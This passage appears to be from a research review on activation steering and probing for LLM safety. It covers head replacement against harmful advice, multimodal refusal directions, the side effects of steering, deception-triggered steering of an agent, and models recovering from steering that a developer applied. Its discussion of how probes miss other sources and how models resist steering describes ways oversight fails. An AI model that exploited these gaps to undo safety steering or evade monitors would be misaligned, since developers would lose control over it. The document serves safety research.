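| Harmful model, untreated | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples added to the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Replacing the 17 heads worked far better than removing one direction, which is consistent with several components contributing to the harmful behaviour. However, the comparison is uneven because removing a direction only deletes information, while replacing heads also supplies the original model's computations on the same question. A fairer test would only delete the heads' contributions, or would replace the activity along the single direction with the original model's values.

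The researcher also added the direction to the original model. A multiple-choice score fell from 25.1 to −0.2, which suggested that the model now preferred harmful advice. But of its 15 written answers, 9 were still safe and only 2 were unsafe, compared with 14 safe answers before steering and 12 with a random direction. The score made the effect look much larger than it was, so steering tests need to include the answers that users would see.

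With only 36 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of safe answers are about 59–86% for replacing heads and 16–44% for removing the direction. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference, but the experiment used one random seed, so it can't show how much the results would vary across training runs. The method also worked on a version of Llama-3.1-8B, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the researcher adjusted a setting. The method has no obvious use when a developer has no safe version of the model to copy from.

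### One refusal direction for text, images and video

Steering along a single direction has worked better for refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculated a refusal direction from text and used it to make models refuse harmful images and videos. At first, the steering also made the models refuse many harmless images, because almost any image pushed the activations towards refusal.

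To correct for this, they averaged a model's activations on randomly coloured images and subtracted that average, μ, before measuring the refusal signal. In effect, their method changes an activation h as follows:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here d is the unit-length refusal direction, and r is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of two averages, one for text the model accepts and one for text it refuses. The method steers one chosen layer while the model reads the request and generates the first token of its answer.

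The table shows the percentage of images refused and accuracy on MMMU, a general test with images, before and after steering:

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
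| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

The low refusal rate on safe images does not reflect a serious side effect in Qwen3.5, whose accuracy on MMMU fell by a quarter. Refusal of harmful videos also rose in all four models that could process them, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL.

Steering every layer reduced InternVL's accuracy on a harder version of MMMU from 36.5% to 18% and almost eliminated refusal of unsafe images in Gemma and Molmo2. This is good evidence that one well-chosen layer can be easier to control than many. It does not show that refusal has only one source, because strengthening one signal works whether or not the model has another.

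### Side effects of steering

A direction can be the only source of one behaviour and still affect many others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured these side effects by testing five steering methods on three models with between two and eight billion parameters. They steered harmfulness, hallucination and bias, and checked the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

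$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\right)^2}$$

where y_i is the score on dataset i before steering and n is the number of datasets outside the category being steered. If steering changes one of four scores by 10 points and leaves the other three alone, entanglement is 5. Improvements and losses both count, so a high value means unpredictable effects and not necessarily harmful ones.

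Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and treating the model as human, were among the most affected, with losses of up to 76%, while reasoning scores changed little. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering against one type of bias could make another worse. A developer who tests only the target behaviour and general reasoning could miss these effects.

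By default, the researchers rejected directions that changed the model's answers to ordinary requests too much. Without this check, steering was sometimes more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which acts only when the activations match a chosen pattern, usually kept the added effectiveness with fewer side effects. It worked badly for bias, probably because the test questions resembled the ordinary requests used to set the condition. It also relies on a detector, so it doesn't correct requests that the detector misses.

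Steering can also be too strong. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered an agent only when a detector predicted deception. The share of honest outcomes peaked at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonest outcomes fell further, but invalid ones increased. A developer who counted only dishonest outcomes would have chosen 2.5, even though it produced fewer honest ones.

### When a model recovers from steering

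Some models can partly recover from steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a probability question by discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability.

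The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a response only if the model visibly started again and its last attempt was better than its first. This happened in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials with Llama-3.3-70B and in less than 1% of trials with four smaller models. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model restarted an answer. The measure misses recoveries without a visible restart, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size, training and model design.

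Reading its own text explains much of how the model notices the error. When researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. How the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With steering still active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text of similar length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

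Internal features also play some part. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction reduced the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar random features did not reduce it. The model may be able to recover because steering changes the activations but leaves the user's question in the context, where later attention heads can read it again. If so, the model has a second source of information about what to write, even if the steered direction has no backup.

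Resistance could protect a model from being steered towards harm, but it could also undo steering that a developer uses to prevent harm, because the model has no way to distinguish the two. An instruction to return to the topic raised the rate to 14.8%, so a prompt meant to keep a model focused might also make it harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues tested only steering towards irrelevant subjects, so they don't know whether models resist steering towards honesty or refusal in the same way.

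### Is one source easier to supervise?

The claim is most plausible when a developer knows the source, has shown that it controls the behaviour and has ruled out other sources. If an accurate probe then finds the source inactive, that is good evidence that the behaviour won't occur. If another source might exist, the probe shows only that the known one is inactive. Training that ties a concept to a chosen location could help developers rule out other sources.

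Extra sources can make a feature easier to detect if they are active together, because a monitor has more chances to detect it. Detection is harder when the sources act in different situations or take a form that the probe can't read, as may be true of the refusal directions with almost no linear activation in Coalson and Hong's models. For steering, extra sources are a greater problem for suppressing a behaviour than for strengthening it. Any source that remains may be enough to produce the behaviour, while a developer may need to act on only one to strengthen it.

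None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of sources. They compare different probes, tasks or steering methods, and the number of sources for the feature is usually unknown. Researchers could test the effect directly by training otherwise similar models to have one source or several, then giving each the same budget for probes and steering. They could compare missed cases at a fixed false-alarm rate, including on new kinds of data, and measure how much each model's other abilities decline when steering suppresses the feature completely.
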